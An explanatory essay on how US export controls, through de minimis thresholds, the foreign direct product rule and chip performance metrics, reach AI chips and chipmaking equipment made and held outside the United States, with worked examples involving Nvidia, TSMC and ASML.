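# How far extraterritorial export rules can govern AI compute held by other countries

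## How can one country's export law apply to computers in another?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. Most industrial countries control exports of weapons and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and they mostly apply these controls to what leaves their own territory. United States regulations also cover many products that a foreign company makes in a foreign factory and sells to a foreign customer, if the product has one of a few defined connections to American goods or technology. Such rules are called extraterritorial because they apply to conduct or goods outside the territory of the state that wrote them.

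Since October 2022 the US government has used this reach to control compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, which in practice mostly means specialised chips in data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issued the rules for military reasons. It argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve weapons and surveillance systems. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so a control that stopped at the American border would miss most of the trade.

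### From a design in California to a data centre in Malaysia

Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market for AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. It designs the chips, and other companies manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a physical pattern of billions of transistors. Three suppliers dominate that software: Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned American business.

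The finished design goes as a data file to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States come close to matching it. TSMC depends on machines it can't build itself. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the finest patterns need. Other machines deposit thin films on the wafer and etch parts of them away, over hundreds of steps. These machines come largely from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

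The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes much of the rest. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, again mostly in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, also Taiwanese, build the packages into servers at plants in several countries. The servers then go to the customer, such as a data centre operator in Malaysia.

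The chip never has to enter the United States, but American companies designed it, wrote most of the design software and built many of the machines in the factory. In *The Silicon Curtain*, the trade lawyer Rapa (2024) describes this as the basis of the whole strategy: the United States makes a relatively small share of the world's chips but contributes heavily to the know-how and software behind them, and BIS has used that contribution as leverage.

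Other countries also control scarce steps in the chip supply chain, and they have their own export laws. Japan put advanced lithography and other chipmaking equipment on its national control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. American law therefore overlaps with Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese law along that chain.

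### Who writes the rules, and on what authority

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress directed the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. Jurisdiction attaches to the item, so a Malaysian company that has never done business in the United States can break American law by reselling a server. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If a foreign company is out of reach of American prosecutors, BIS can still cut it off from American goods.

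The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It often does so by "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. When companies objected to this in 2022, BIS answered that the 2018 Act allows it to impose controls without proposing them first. BIS doesn't always write its rules itself. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres.

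The regulations set out how much of its statutory authority BIS has chosen to use, and they expressly leave open how far that authority extends. BIS can therefore change the limits of American jurisdiction over a Taiwanese chip overnight by amending a paragraph. Complying with the regulations does not excuse anyone from another country's law, so a company facing conflicting requirements has to resolve the conflict itself.

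### The working vocabulary

Three kinds of movement can require permission. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as a server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if the item was never shipped from the United States. An *in-country transfer* is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country, as when the Malaysian operator sells its servers to another company in Malaysia.

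This scheme is poorly suited to renting the servers out over the internet, because the hardware stays in the same place with the same owner. Until November 2026, that left a gap between the controls on shipping a chip and the controls on using it remotely.

A *licence* is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. A *licence exception* is a standing authorisation to go ahead without applying, under stated conditions. Whether a company needs either depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

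The Commerce Control List identifies each item by an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. A D in that position stands for software, and an E for technology, meaning technical know-how. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. BIS also added entries ending in ".z" for products from other parts of the list that contain equally powerful chips, so that a seller can't escape the control by classifying an AI server as, for example, encryption equipment. Ordinary goods not on the list are labeled EAR99 and can mostly be exported freely.

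The US sorts destinations into *country groups*. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and many chip rules apply to D:5 and Macau. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover wider sets of countries about which the US has national security or missile concerns, while A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other partners.

BIS keeps an *Entity List* of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, often even for goods that would not otherwise need one. Some entries carry footnotes that trigger special rules for foreign-made products. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

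Much of this depends on what the seller knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines *knowledge* to include both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning others. A distributor in Singapore who deliberately avoids asking where the servers are going may therefore meet the legal definition of knowledge.

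### Four ways to come under the regulations

The first question is whether the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to an item at all. If they do, the item is "subject to the EAR", which the Bureau of Industry and Security warns readers not to confuse with needing a licence. Many items under US jurisdiction can be shipped without one.

An item comes within that jurisdiction in one of these ways:

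- It is in the United States, even if only passing through between two other countries.
- It is of US origin, wherever in the world it now is. A chip from an American factory stays subject to the EAR after any number of resales.
- A foreign company made it but built in controlled American content above a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. This is the *de minimis* rule.
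- A foreign company made it using specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. This is the *foreign direct product rule*, and the product need not contain a single American part.

BIS also restricts some activities of American citizens, residents and companies wherever they are. An American engineer at a foreign chip plant may therefore face a prohibition that doesn't bind the plant, and Rapa raises this as a problem for employers. The regulations don't cover published information or the results of open research.

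The Nvidia accelerator on its way to Malaysia was made in Taiwan and was never in the United States. Its American content may or may not reach the threshold. The direct product rule still puts it under US jurisdiction, because TSMC made the chip with American software and tools. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to any destination. Jurisdiction can also begin before there is a working chip. In its answers to companies' questions on the *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that the version for certain Entity List companies covers unfinished wafers.

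### Measuring a chip

To control powerful chips and leave the rest alone, BIS needed a number for "powerful". Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the operation that takes up most of an AI model's running time. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. In practice, one can multiply the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number being multiplied.

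The measure multiplies speed by bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, so the product stays about the same and a maker gains nothing by quoting the more flattering figure. If the products differ, the highest one is used.

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a published peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the speed is 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 gives 4,992 again. The main threshold is 4,800, so the A100 falls just inside the control. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed in 2024, reaches about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 36,000, or seven and a half times the threshold. (Nvidia's headline figure for the B200 is twice as high, but it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. BIS counts the speed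 without it.)

If the rule set a threshold on TPP alone, chipmakers could avoid it by selling several smaller chips in place of one big one. The October 2023 rule therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, has a performance density of about 6.0.

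Under that rule, the stricter category, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming processors, fall outside both categories if their TPP is under 4,800.

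### What the 2022 and 2023 controls required

On 7 October 2022 BIS created the control-list numbers for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and required a licence to send these chips and computers to China. The same rule restricted certain chipmaking equipment, supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and help from Americans to those factories. A year later BIS rewrote the chip thresholds and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, many of them in the Middle East and Asia. From 17 November 2023 a seller needed a licence for any destination in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. By default, BIS would refuse applications for D:5 countries and Macau and approve most others.

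The 2023 rule also required a licence for deliveries anywhere to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary in a friendlier country. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that this requirement was still in force, after companies had asked BIS whether later changes had removed it.

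In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. Four months later, under a new administration, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review.

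The rule of 19 November 2026, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added five countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion to unauthorised users: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The shipment to the Malaysian data centre therefore now needs a licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent.

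### Three kinds of foreign-held compute

How much any of this amounts to depends on which computers one has in mind.

American control is strongest over chips that a foreign buyer has ordered but not yet received. The seller needs permission before shipping and is usually a company with a lot to lose in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned this way when asked why it had given industry so little notice in 2022. It replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

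Chips already installed abroad are harder to control. They remain subject to the EAR, so the owner may need a licence to sell them, send them to another country or put them to a different use. But an owner who keeps running them as before isn't exporting, reexporting or transferring anything, and Washington can withhold little except support and future chips. The November 2026 rule is meant to extend control to some of these machines. Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat still concerns chips the operator has yet to buy, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

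Neither the content rule nor the direct product rule applies to a chip made without any American parts, software, technology or tools, however powerful the chip is. This category is smaller than the number of Chinese-branded chips might suggest, because a processor that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory makes can still be a direct product of American technology if the factory etched it on American machines. It then has the same legal status as the Nvidia chip, though BIS has far less power to stop its sale inside China.

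## When do American parts bring a foreign-made product under US law?

The *de minimis* rule covers products that foreign companies build with American parts. The Latin phrase refers to amounts too small to matter legally. Until March 1987, a foreign-made product came under US export rules if it contained any American content, "no matter how small" (BIS 2008). A German machine with one American switch could need US permission to leave Germany. BIS now uses thresholds that limit US jurisdiction to products with a larger share of sensitive American parts.

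For most destinations, American parts bring a foreign-made product under US law when they make up more than 25 per cent of its value. For country groups E:1 and E:2, a few heavily embargoed states including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, the share must be more than 10 per cent. China is in neither group, so the 25 per cent threshold applies to it, as it does to France. When China announced a comparable rule for its rare earths in October 2025, it set the threshold at 0.1 per cent.

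### Which parts count, and at what price

Many of the American parts in a foreign machine don't count at all. The calculation includes only "controlled" content, and whether a part is controlled depends on where the finished product is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the method in a supplement to its regulations, and it comes down to four steps:

1. The maker checks whether the finished product would need a US licence for its destination if it were under US jurisdiction. If not, there is nothing to calculate.
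2. The maker lists every American item in the product and finds its control-list number.
3. For each item, the maker works out whether BIS would require a licence to send that item, in the form in which it arrived at the factory, to the product's destination. If so, the item counts. Items that could go without a licence don't count, and neither do those that could go under License Exception GBS, which covers shipments to a broad group of friendlier countries.
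4. The maker adds up the value of the items that count, divides it by the value of the product and multiplies by 100.

A part counts in the calculation only if the product needs it to function, customers normally get it with the product, and it is reexported with the product. An American machine that was used to build the product but stayed in the factory therefore does not count. The supplement also excludes technology and source code that the maker used to design or produce the product.

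The maker values the American parts at their fair market price in the country of manufacture, which is usually what it paid for them. It values the product at the fair market price in the market where the product is sold. If the maker and its American supplier belong to the same corporate group and trade at a discount, the maker must use the price an unrelated customer would pay. It can't deduct depreciation, but it doesn't have to follow American accounting standards.

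### One machine, three destinations

Suppose a German company builds a machine that inspects circuit boards and sells it for $1 million. The machine contains an American laser that cost $240,000 and American motors and cables that cost $90,000. BIS would require a licence to send the laser to China, but not to France. The motors and cables are EAR99 goods and need no licence for either country. Suppose also that the machine itself is of a kind that needs a licence for China.

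American parts make up 33 per cent of the machine's value, but only the laser counts for a sale to China. The laser costs $240,000 and the machine sells for $1,000,000, so the share is 24 per cent and the machine does not fall under US law. If the company fits a better laser costing $260,000 and keeps the machine's price the same, the share rises to 26 per cent and the machine does fall under US law.

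For France, neither laser counts as controlled content, so the controlled share of both versions is zero. For North Korea, both lasers count, because BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* treat even EAR99 goods, apart from food and medicines, as controlled content. The threshold there is 10 per cent.

| Destination | Parts that count | Threshold | With the $240,000 laser | With the $260,000 laser |
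|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | None | 25% | 0%, outside | 0%, outside |
| China | Laser | 25% | 24%, outside | 26%, inside |
| North Korea | Laser, motors and cables | 10% | 33%, inside | 35%, inside |

The buyer's identity does not affect these figures. If the Chinese customer is on the Entity List, BIS may require a licence to send it even the motors and cables. But under the supplement, makers disregard licence requirements that come from the Entity List and from BIS's other rules on particular users and uses in this calculation. The cheaper version of the machine therefore stays at 24 per cent. If BIS did count such parts, the share would rise to 33 per cent. An article on the legal news site JD Supra considered that change for sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and concluded that it would restrict "an enormous number" of foreign goods with off-the-shelf American parts.

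The maker may include bundled American software in the calculation only if it is EAR99 or on the control list solely for anti-terrorism reasons. A program is "bundled" with a machine if it is configured for that machine and travels with it, even if nobody has installed it yet. Software in these two categories seldom needs a licence for China, so it seldom adds to the figure for China, though it can add to the one for North Korea. The maker has to assess any more sensitive program separately. American software that the maker sends out on its own, such as a later upgrade, gets no threshold, so it is subject to US law even if the machine is not.

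### Products with no threshold

For some products, BIS has kept or restored something like the pre-1987 rule, so any amount of the specified American content brings them under US law. Many of these cases concern military goods, satellites or encryption, but a few bear on compute.

One provision covers high-performance computers. No threshold applies to a foreign-made computer that exceeds a set performance limit, contains American chips (other than memory) from control-list entry 3A001, and is going to a "Computer Tier 3" country, a group that includes China. For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the limit is lower, and American high-speed interconnects have the same effect as the chips. The limit is measured in "adjusted peak performance", which is based on the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. The provision fits a traditional supercomputer better than an AI cluster, because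 AI models mostly use much shorter numbers and the accelerators that run them generally fall under a different entry, 3A090.

The provisions on chipmaking tools are newer and stricter. In December 2024 BIS removed the threshold for a long list of advanced machines bound for China, Macau or another D:5 country. Unless the exporting country is exempt, a machine on the list comes under US law if it contains one American-made integrated circuit from the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the control list. Those categories include everyday microcontrollers, so a ten-dollar chip can bring a ten-million-dollar machine under US jurisdiction even if the chip normally needs no licence for China and would not count in the percentage calculation.

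A companion provision covers most other chipmaking equipment. At first it applied only to sales to companies BIS had marked with "footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their links to advanced chip production. By August 2026 BIS had extended it to any factory in China, Macau or another D:5 country, if the seller knows the factory will use the equipment to make advanced processors or DRAM.

BIS was issuing direct product rules for tools that contain foreign chips made with American technology, and it added both provisions so that tools containing American chips would face the same control, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Without these provisions, a toolmaker could have been worse off using a Taiwanese chip than an American one.

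The November 2026 rule on data centres also denies *de minimis* relief for the uses it restricts, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The exception for countries with their own controls

A rule of October 2023 had already removed the threshold for some lithography machines. It covers scanners that print with light of 193 nanometres or longer and can align one layer of a chip's pattern on the next to within 2.4 nanometres, but not to within 1.5. Two of ASML's older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, met that description. The removal applies if the buyer will use the machine to develop or produce advanced logic chips, broadly those of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later.

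The ordinary threshold applies again only if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own export control list. BIS (2023) explained that it "does not need to impose additional controls" where another country maintains an equivalent control. BIS keeps jurisdiction over machines from all other countries, including over later resales.

When BIS issued the rule, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that only Japan qualified. Any American content in an ASML scanner of this type therefore gave BIS authority over its sale to an advanced Chinese logic factory. After the Netherlands listed the machines in September 2024, ASML had to apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for permission to make these sales.

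The clause gives other governments a practical reason to copy the American list. A government that copies it keeps the decision over its own exports, and its companies deal with their own officials. If it refuses, its toolmakers gain little, because BIS can still block the sale. The United States also benefits, because ASML could not escape the Dutch control by removing the American parts from its machines. Dutch law applies to everything that leaves the Netherlands, whatever is inside it.

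The clause is weak because it depends only on whether the machine is on a list, and doesn't require the other government to refuse the applications that BIS would have refused. The Netherlands could in principle license a sale that BIS would have stopped, and the zero threshold would still not apply.

BIS took a more generous approach with the advanced tools it added in December 2024. An exporter is exempt if it is in a country on a published list, or in any country with equivalent controls, unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The original list included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS explained that the listed governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have the authority to control the most important tools. A country can therefore be listed before it has used that authority.

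### Why the rule suits machines better than AI chips

The American share of a product's value is a sensible test for something like a lithography machine. The manufacturer buys lasers, pumps, sensors and control boards, each with an invoice and a country of origin, and the American parts are physically in the machine when it ships. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, for instance, use a light source from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. Because the two companies belong to the same group, the calculation would have to use the price an outside customer would pay for the light source.

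An AI chip has few parts in this sense. The American contribution to an Nvidia accelerator made in Taiwan is mostly design, software and factory machines. Under the supplement, technology and source code used to design or produce a product are not "incorporated" in it, and the machines never leave TSMC's plant. The chip may therefore count as having little or no American content, even though Nvidia's customers pay far more for the American design than for the silicon.

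The *de minimis* guidelines don't say outright where a chip originates if one country designs it and another fabricates it. But in its 2024 rule, BIS distinguishes controlled chips and computers of American origin from those made with American technology, which suggests that the technology alone does not make a chip American. BIS also says it added direct product rules for AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 because manufacturers outside the United States make many of the controlled items.

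Where the chips are made can therefore change the result, even if the server trains the same models at the same speed. Suppose a Taiwanese company assembles a server with eight $30,000 accelerators and sells it for $320,000. If TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and they count as Taiwanese, they add nothing to the American share. If the same chips came from TSMC's plant in Arizona, they would be American content that needs a licence for China, and the American share would be $240,000 ÷ $320,000, or 75 per cent.

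Servers also contain network cards and security chips that encrypt data. If one of these parts is American and falls under the main encryption controls, the server can qualify for a threshold only if BIS's encryption exception, License Exception ENC, covers the part.

### A calculation in the maker's hands

The German company in the example could take its machine out of US jurisdiction by going back to the cheaper laser. It could also buy a Japanese laser, which would reduce the Chinese figure to zero. Companies warned BIS about this incentive after the 2022 controls. One commenter wrote that the restrictions on supplying toolmaking in China would lead companies there, including American and allied ones, to replace American items with foreign ones. The comment concerned a control on how buyers use American goods, not the *de minimis* rule, but the incentive is the same. BIS responded with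 a temporary licence for companies based in the United States and partner countries.

Changes in price or exchange rates can also move a product across the line. If the company raised its price from $1 million to $1.05 million, the American share of the machine with the $260,000 laser would fall to 24.8 per cent. The higher price would have to be a real market price, but a manufacturer with a strong product can often charge one. If the company sells in euros and buys its laser in dollars, a 5 per cent rise in the dollar lifts the American share of the 24 per cent machine to 25.2 per cent. The regulations reduce this effect somewhat by letting makers use past or projected values, as long as these agree with their documents.

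The company does this calculation itself and, for hardware, sends nothing to BIS. It must keep a record of its method, including whether it used actual market prices or derived them from comparable sales or costs, in case BIS asks. BIS checks in advance only when a company relies on the threshold for foreign *technology* mixed with American technology. The company must then file a one-time report describing the technology, its value and the reasoning behind that value. If it hears nothing within thirty days, it may go ahead, though BIS can still object later.

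A zero threshold removes most of this room for judgement because there is no percentage to dispute. The product must still contain at least one American part of the specified kind. If a toolmaker replaces the last American chip in a machine with a Taiwanese one, the *de minimis* rule no longer covers the machine, and BIS needs another ground for jurisdiction over it.

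## How does US law reach chips that contain no American parts?

The foreign direct product rule puts most of the world's AI chips, and many of the machines that make chips, under US jurisdiction because of how they were made.

In August 2026, section 734.9 of the regulations contained eleven lettered versions of the rule, and the one for companies on the Entity List had three versions of its own. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026), a legal comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, sorts their conditions into three kinds, which can be called the item test, the production test and the destination test.

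The *item test* concerns what the product is. Some versions cover only AI chips or only military goods, and a few cover any product. The *production test* concerns what the maker used to produce the product. The *destination test* concerns where the product is going, who will get it or what they will do with it. In most of the newer versions, a product meets the destination test only if the seller has "knowledge" of these facts.

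A product that passes every test in at least one version is subject to the EAR, though it may not need a licence.

### Two routes through the production test

US rules can reach a chip by the shorter route if it is the *direct product* of listed technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it. If an engineer in Taipei lays out a chip with Cadence's software, the layout file is a direct product of that software. It is less clear whether the finished chip is too, since a factory has to make it from the file. This usually doesn't matter, because the longer route covers the chip anyway.

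The longer route applies when the plant that makes the product, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself a direct product of listed American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment.

"Listed" refers to particular entries on the Commerce Control List. The version of the rule for AI chips names 27 of them, covering software and know-how for electronics, computers, telecommunications and encryption. Some are sensitive, but others, such as 3E991, cover fairly ordinary electronics know-how that an American company could send to Taiwan without a licence. BIS can therefore have jurisdiction over what a foreign company makes with American technology, even if that technology needed no licence to export.

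The plant route requires technology or software of US origin, but for AI chips the shorter route can rely on any listed technology that is subject to the EAR, even if it was developed abroad.

### Why one machine is enough

Equipment counts as "major" if it is essential to production, whatever its size or price. Suppose a Taiwanese chip plant has a thousand machines, and 999 of them come from companies that used no American technology. The last is a tester built to an American design. If the plant can't turn out finished chips without testing them, the tester is essential, and every chip that goes through it meets the production test. This is true even if the tester accounts for only a thousandth of the plant's cost, because the definition sets no minimum percentage.

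A plant with two testers could in principle keep the two streams of chips apart, but real plants have little chance of doing so because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns repeatedly to the same types of machine. No advanced plant outside China has managed without American tools for deposition, etching or inspection.

Where the machine was made does not matter. Under the regulation, the component counts "whether made in the U.S. or a foreign country", so a tool that Lam Research builds in Malaysia has the same effect as one it builds in California. Teter calls this a "contamination" principle and concludes that the production test is a weak limit on the rule. That seems right for anything electronic. If nearly every modern chip passes the production test, the item and destination tests have to keep ordinary trade outside the rule.

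However, the production test normally reaches only what the plant itself makes. A chip made on a machine derived from American technology meets the test. A toaster containing that chip meets it only if the toaster factory also has American-derived equipment, because the toaster is not a product of the chip plant.

Buyers seldom know which machines a chip plant runs. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can state that its product would fall under the rule for certain destinations or customers. Using it is voluntary, and BIS warns that it isn't the only check a company should make. BIS can also tell a company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR. It may do so orally if it sends written notice within two working days. Companies must comply with the rule even if BIS hasn't notified them.

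### From 1959 to the current versions

The United States adopted the rule in 1959 to control military products that foreign companies made with American know-how. According to Teter, it covered military items and satellites until 2019 with little controversy.

The national security version still has this older, narrower form, with all three tests. BIS must control the item for national security reasons. The technology behind it must be sensitive enough that BIS requires a written assurance from the foreign recipient about where the technology and its products will go. The destination must be in country group D:1, E:1 or E:2, which include China, Russia and the embargoed states. Similar versions apply to satellites and military goods.

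In 2020 BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its affiliates, which it marked with "footnote 1" on the Entity List. This version dropped the item test for anything they bought. In May the plant route covered only chips made to Huawei's own designs, but BIS removed that limit in August. Later versions loosened other tests.

| Version | What the item is | Where or to whom it goes | What BIS loosened |
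|---|---|---|---|
| National security (1959 model) | Items controlled for national security | D:1, E:1 and E:2 countries | Nothing |
| Entity List footnote 1 (2020) | Anything | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Item test dropped, and many more kinds of technology count |
| Russia and Belarus (2022) | Anything with a control-list number, plus goods on two extra lists | Russia, Belarus, occupied Crimea | Production test: all listed technology and software counts |
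| Advanced computing (2022) | AI chips, computers with them, related know-how | China at first, anywhere since 2025 | Destination test, in stages |
| Supercomputer (2022) | Anything | Supercomputers in China or Macau | Item test dropped, with a test of use in its place |
| Entity List footnote 4 (2022) | Anything | Listed companies, many linked to Chinese supercomputing | Item test dropped, and encryption technology counts too |
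| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Listed advanced machines | D:5 countries and Macau | Production test: containing a chip can be enough |
| Entity List footnote 5 (2024) | Most other chipmaking equipment | Listed companies, later also advanced factories in D:5 countries and Macau | Production test: containing a chip can be enough |

Russian and Belarusian military buyers have a stricter version, marked by footnote 3, with no item test.

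Dropping the item test has odd results. Teter lists a Tesla car, a five-year-old Apple laptop and a Sony PlayStation among the goods that now need permission to go to marked companies, though BIS regards none of them as dangerous in itself. The argument applies to footnotes 1 and 4. Teter also extends it to footnote 5, but the regulation limits that version to chipmaking equipment.

The footnote 1 and 4 versions also apply when the marked company isn't the direct customer. If a Taiwanese chipmaker sells chips to a Vietnamese router factory and knows that Huawei has ordered the routers, the chips come under US law at that first sale. This partly makes up for the fact that US jurisdiction over a chip doesn't extend to the product containing it, because BIS can act before the chip is built into that product.

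The printed text of the Entity List versions also covers companies at least half owned by marked ones. That part is not in force, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended its suspension to 10 January 2027.

### How the AI chip version became worldwide

When the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, paragraph (h) of section 734.9, began in October 2022, its destination test covered only China. BIS added more destinations a year later. In January 2025 it extended the rule to all chips that met the item and production tests, "regardless of their destination" (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025).

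That last change was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies had reason to wonder whether paragraph (h) still applied worldwide. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept the paragraph's worldwide scope.

The destination test for AI chips now covers the whole world, so every seller knows that a chip is going to a covered destination, and the test no longer excludes anything. US jurisdiction begins at the plant where the chip is made and continues wherever the chip goes. Only the licence requirement varies with place and buyer. BIS's 2026 control on data centres depends on this continuing jurisdiction because it covers later changes in how an owner uses the chips.

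BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also added a version of the foreign direct product rule for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. This version treated the data centre as the "plant" and the controlled chip as its major component. A foreign company that trained a covered model on Nvidia accelerators in its own country would have made a foreign direct product. BIS never enforced this version, which has had nothing to cover since the November 2026 rule deleted the control-list number for model weights.

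### Machines that merely contain a chip

Before December 2024, a Japanese or Korean toolmaker could stay outside the rule if it used no listed American technology and had no American-derived equipment in its own factory. The chips on its machines' control boards mattered only if they had enough American content to count under the *de minimis* rule.

BIS then extended the production test for chipmaking equipment. A machine now also meets the test if it contains something made in a plant with an American-derived major component. According to an official note to the regulation, one integrated circuit is enough. BIS justified the change by citing the importance of components "that could not be produced without U.S. technology, software, or tools".

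The note also defines making a chip broadly, so that it includes fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging. Suppose a Korean company builds an etching machine of a listed type for a customer in Shanghai. On one of its boards sits a two-dollar microcontroller. A plant with no American tools fabricated it, and a packaging company in Malaysia tested it on equipment built to an American design. The chain then runs as follows:

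American technology → tester in Malaysia → microcontroller → Korean etching machine → Shanghai

The etching machine is subject to the EAR because a chip inside it was tested on American-derived equipment, which the machine's maker probably doesn't know about. Modern chipmaking equipment contains many chips, and few plants or packaging houses operate without any American-derived equipment, so almost any machine of the listed types will meet the rule's production requirement. In practice, the lists of machines and destinations limit the rule, as do BIS's exemptions for exporters in certain allied countries.

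BIS has not added a "contains a chip" clause to the version of the rule for AI chips and servers. It has less need for one because the rule already covers powerful chips themselves, and server factories generally have essential test equipment derived from American technology.

### An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia's B200 is far above the performance threshold, so it meets the item test as a 3A090.a chip. It meets the production test because TSMC makes it with American machines, and BIS could also cite the design software and know-how. Since the rule covers any destination, the chip is under US law as soon as it is made, even if Nvidia has not yet found a buyer.

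Nvidia then needs a licence only for some sales. It can sell the chip to a German cloud company in Frankfurt without one, but it needs one to sell to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company.

*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces companies' later doubts about that second requirement to how the rules were drafted. The requirement began as a control on certain buyers, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its own worldwide scheme, which BIS then didn't enforce.

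TSMC also makes chips for household appliances. If it sells one to a washing-machine maker in Shanghai, the chip meets the production test, as the B200 does, but not the item test, so the advanced computing version of the rule does not restrict the sale. If TSMC sells the same chip to Huawei, it needs BIS's permission, because the footnote 1 version applies and has no item test.

### A Korean design made in the same place

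Suppose a Korean start-up designs an AI accelerator for data centres and has it made in Taiwan. The chip performs 512 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has an area of 650 square millimetres. Its total processing performance is 512 × 8 = 4,096, which is under the main threshold of 4,800. But its performance density is 4,096 ÷ 650, or about 6.3. A data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 counts as 3A090.a if its total processing performance is at least 1,600, so this chip meets the item test.

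The machines at the Taiwanese plant are enough to make the chip subject to the EAR, even though no American designed, made, sold or bought it. Avoiding American design software would not have changed this, and the start-up would have struggled to find an alternative for a chip of this kind. The start-up needs a licence to sell the chip to a data centre in Shanghai, but not to one in Seoul.

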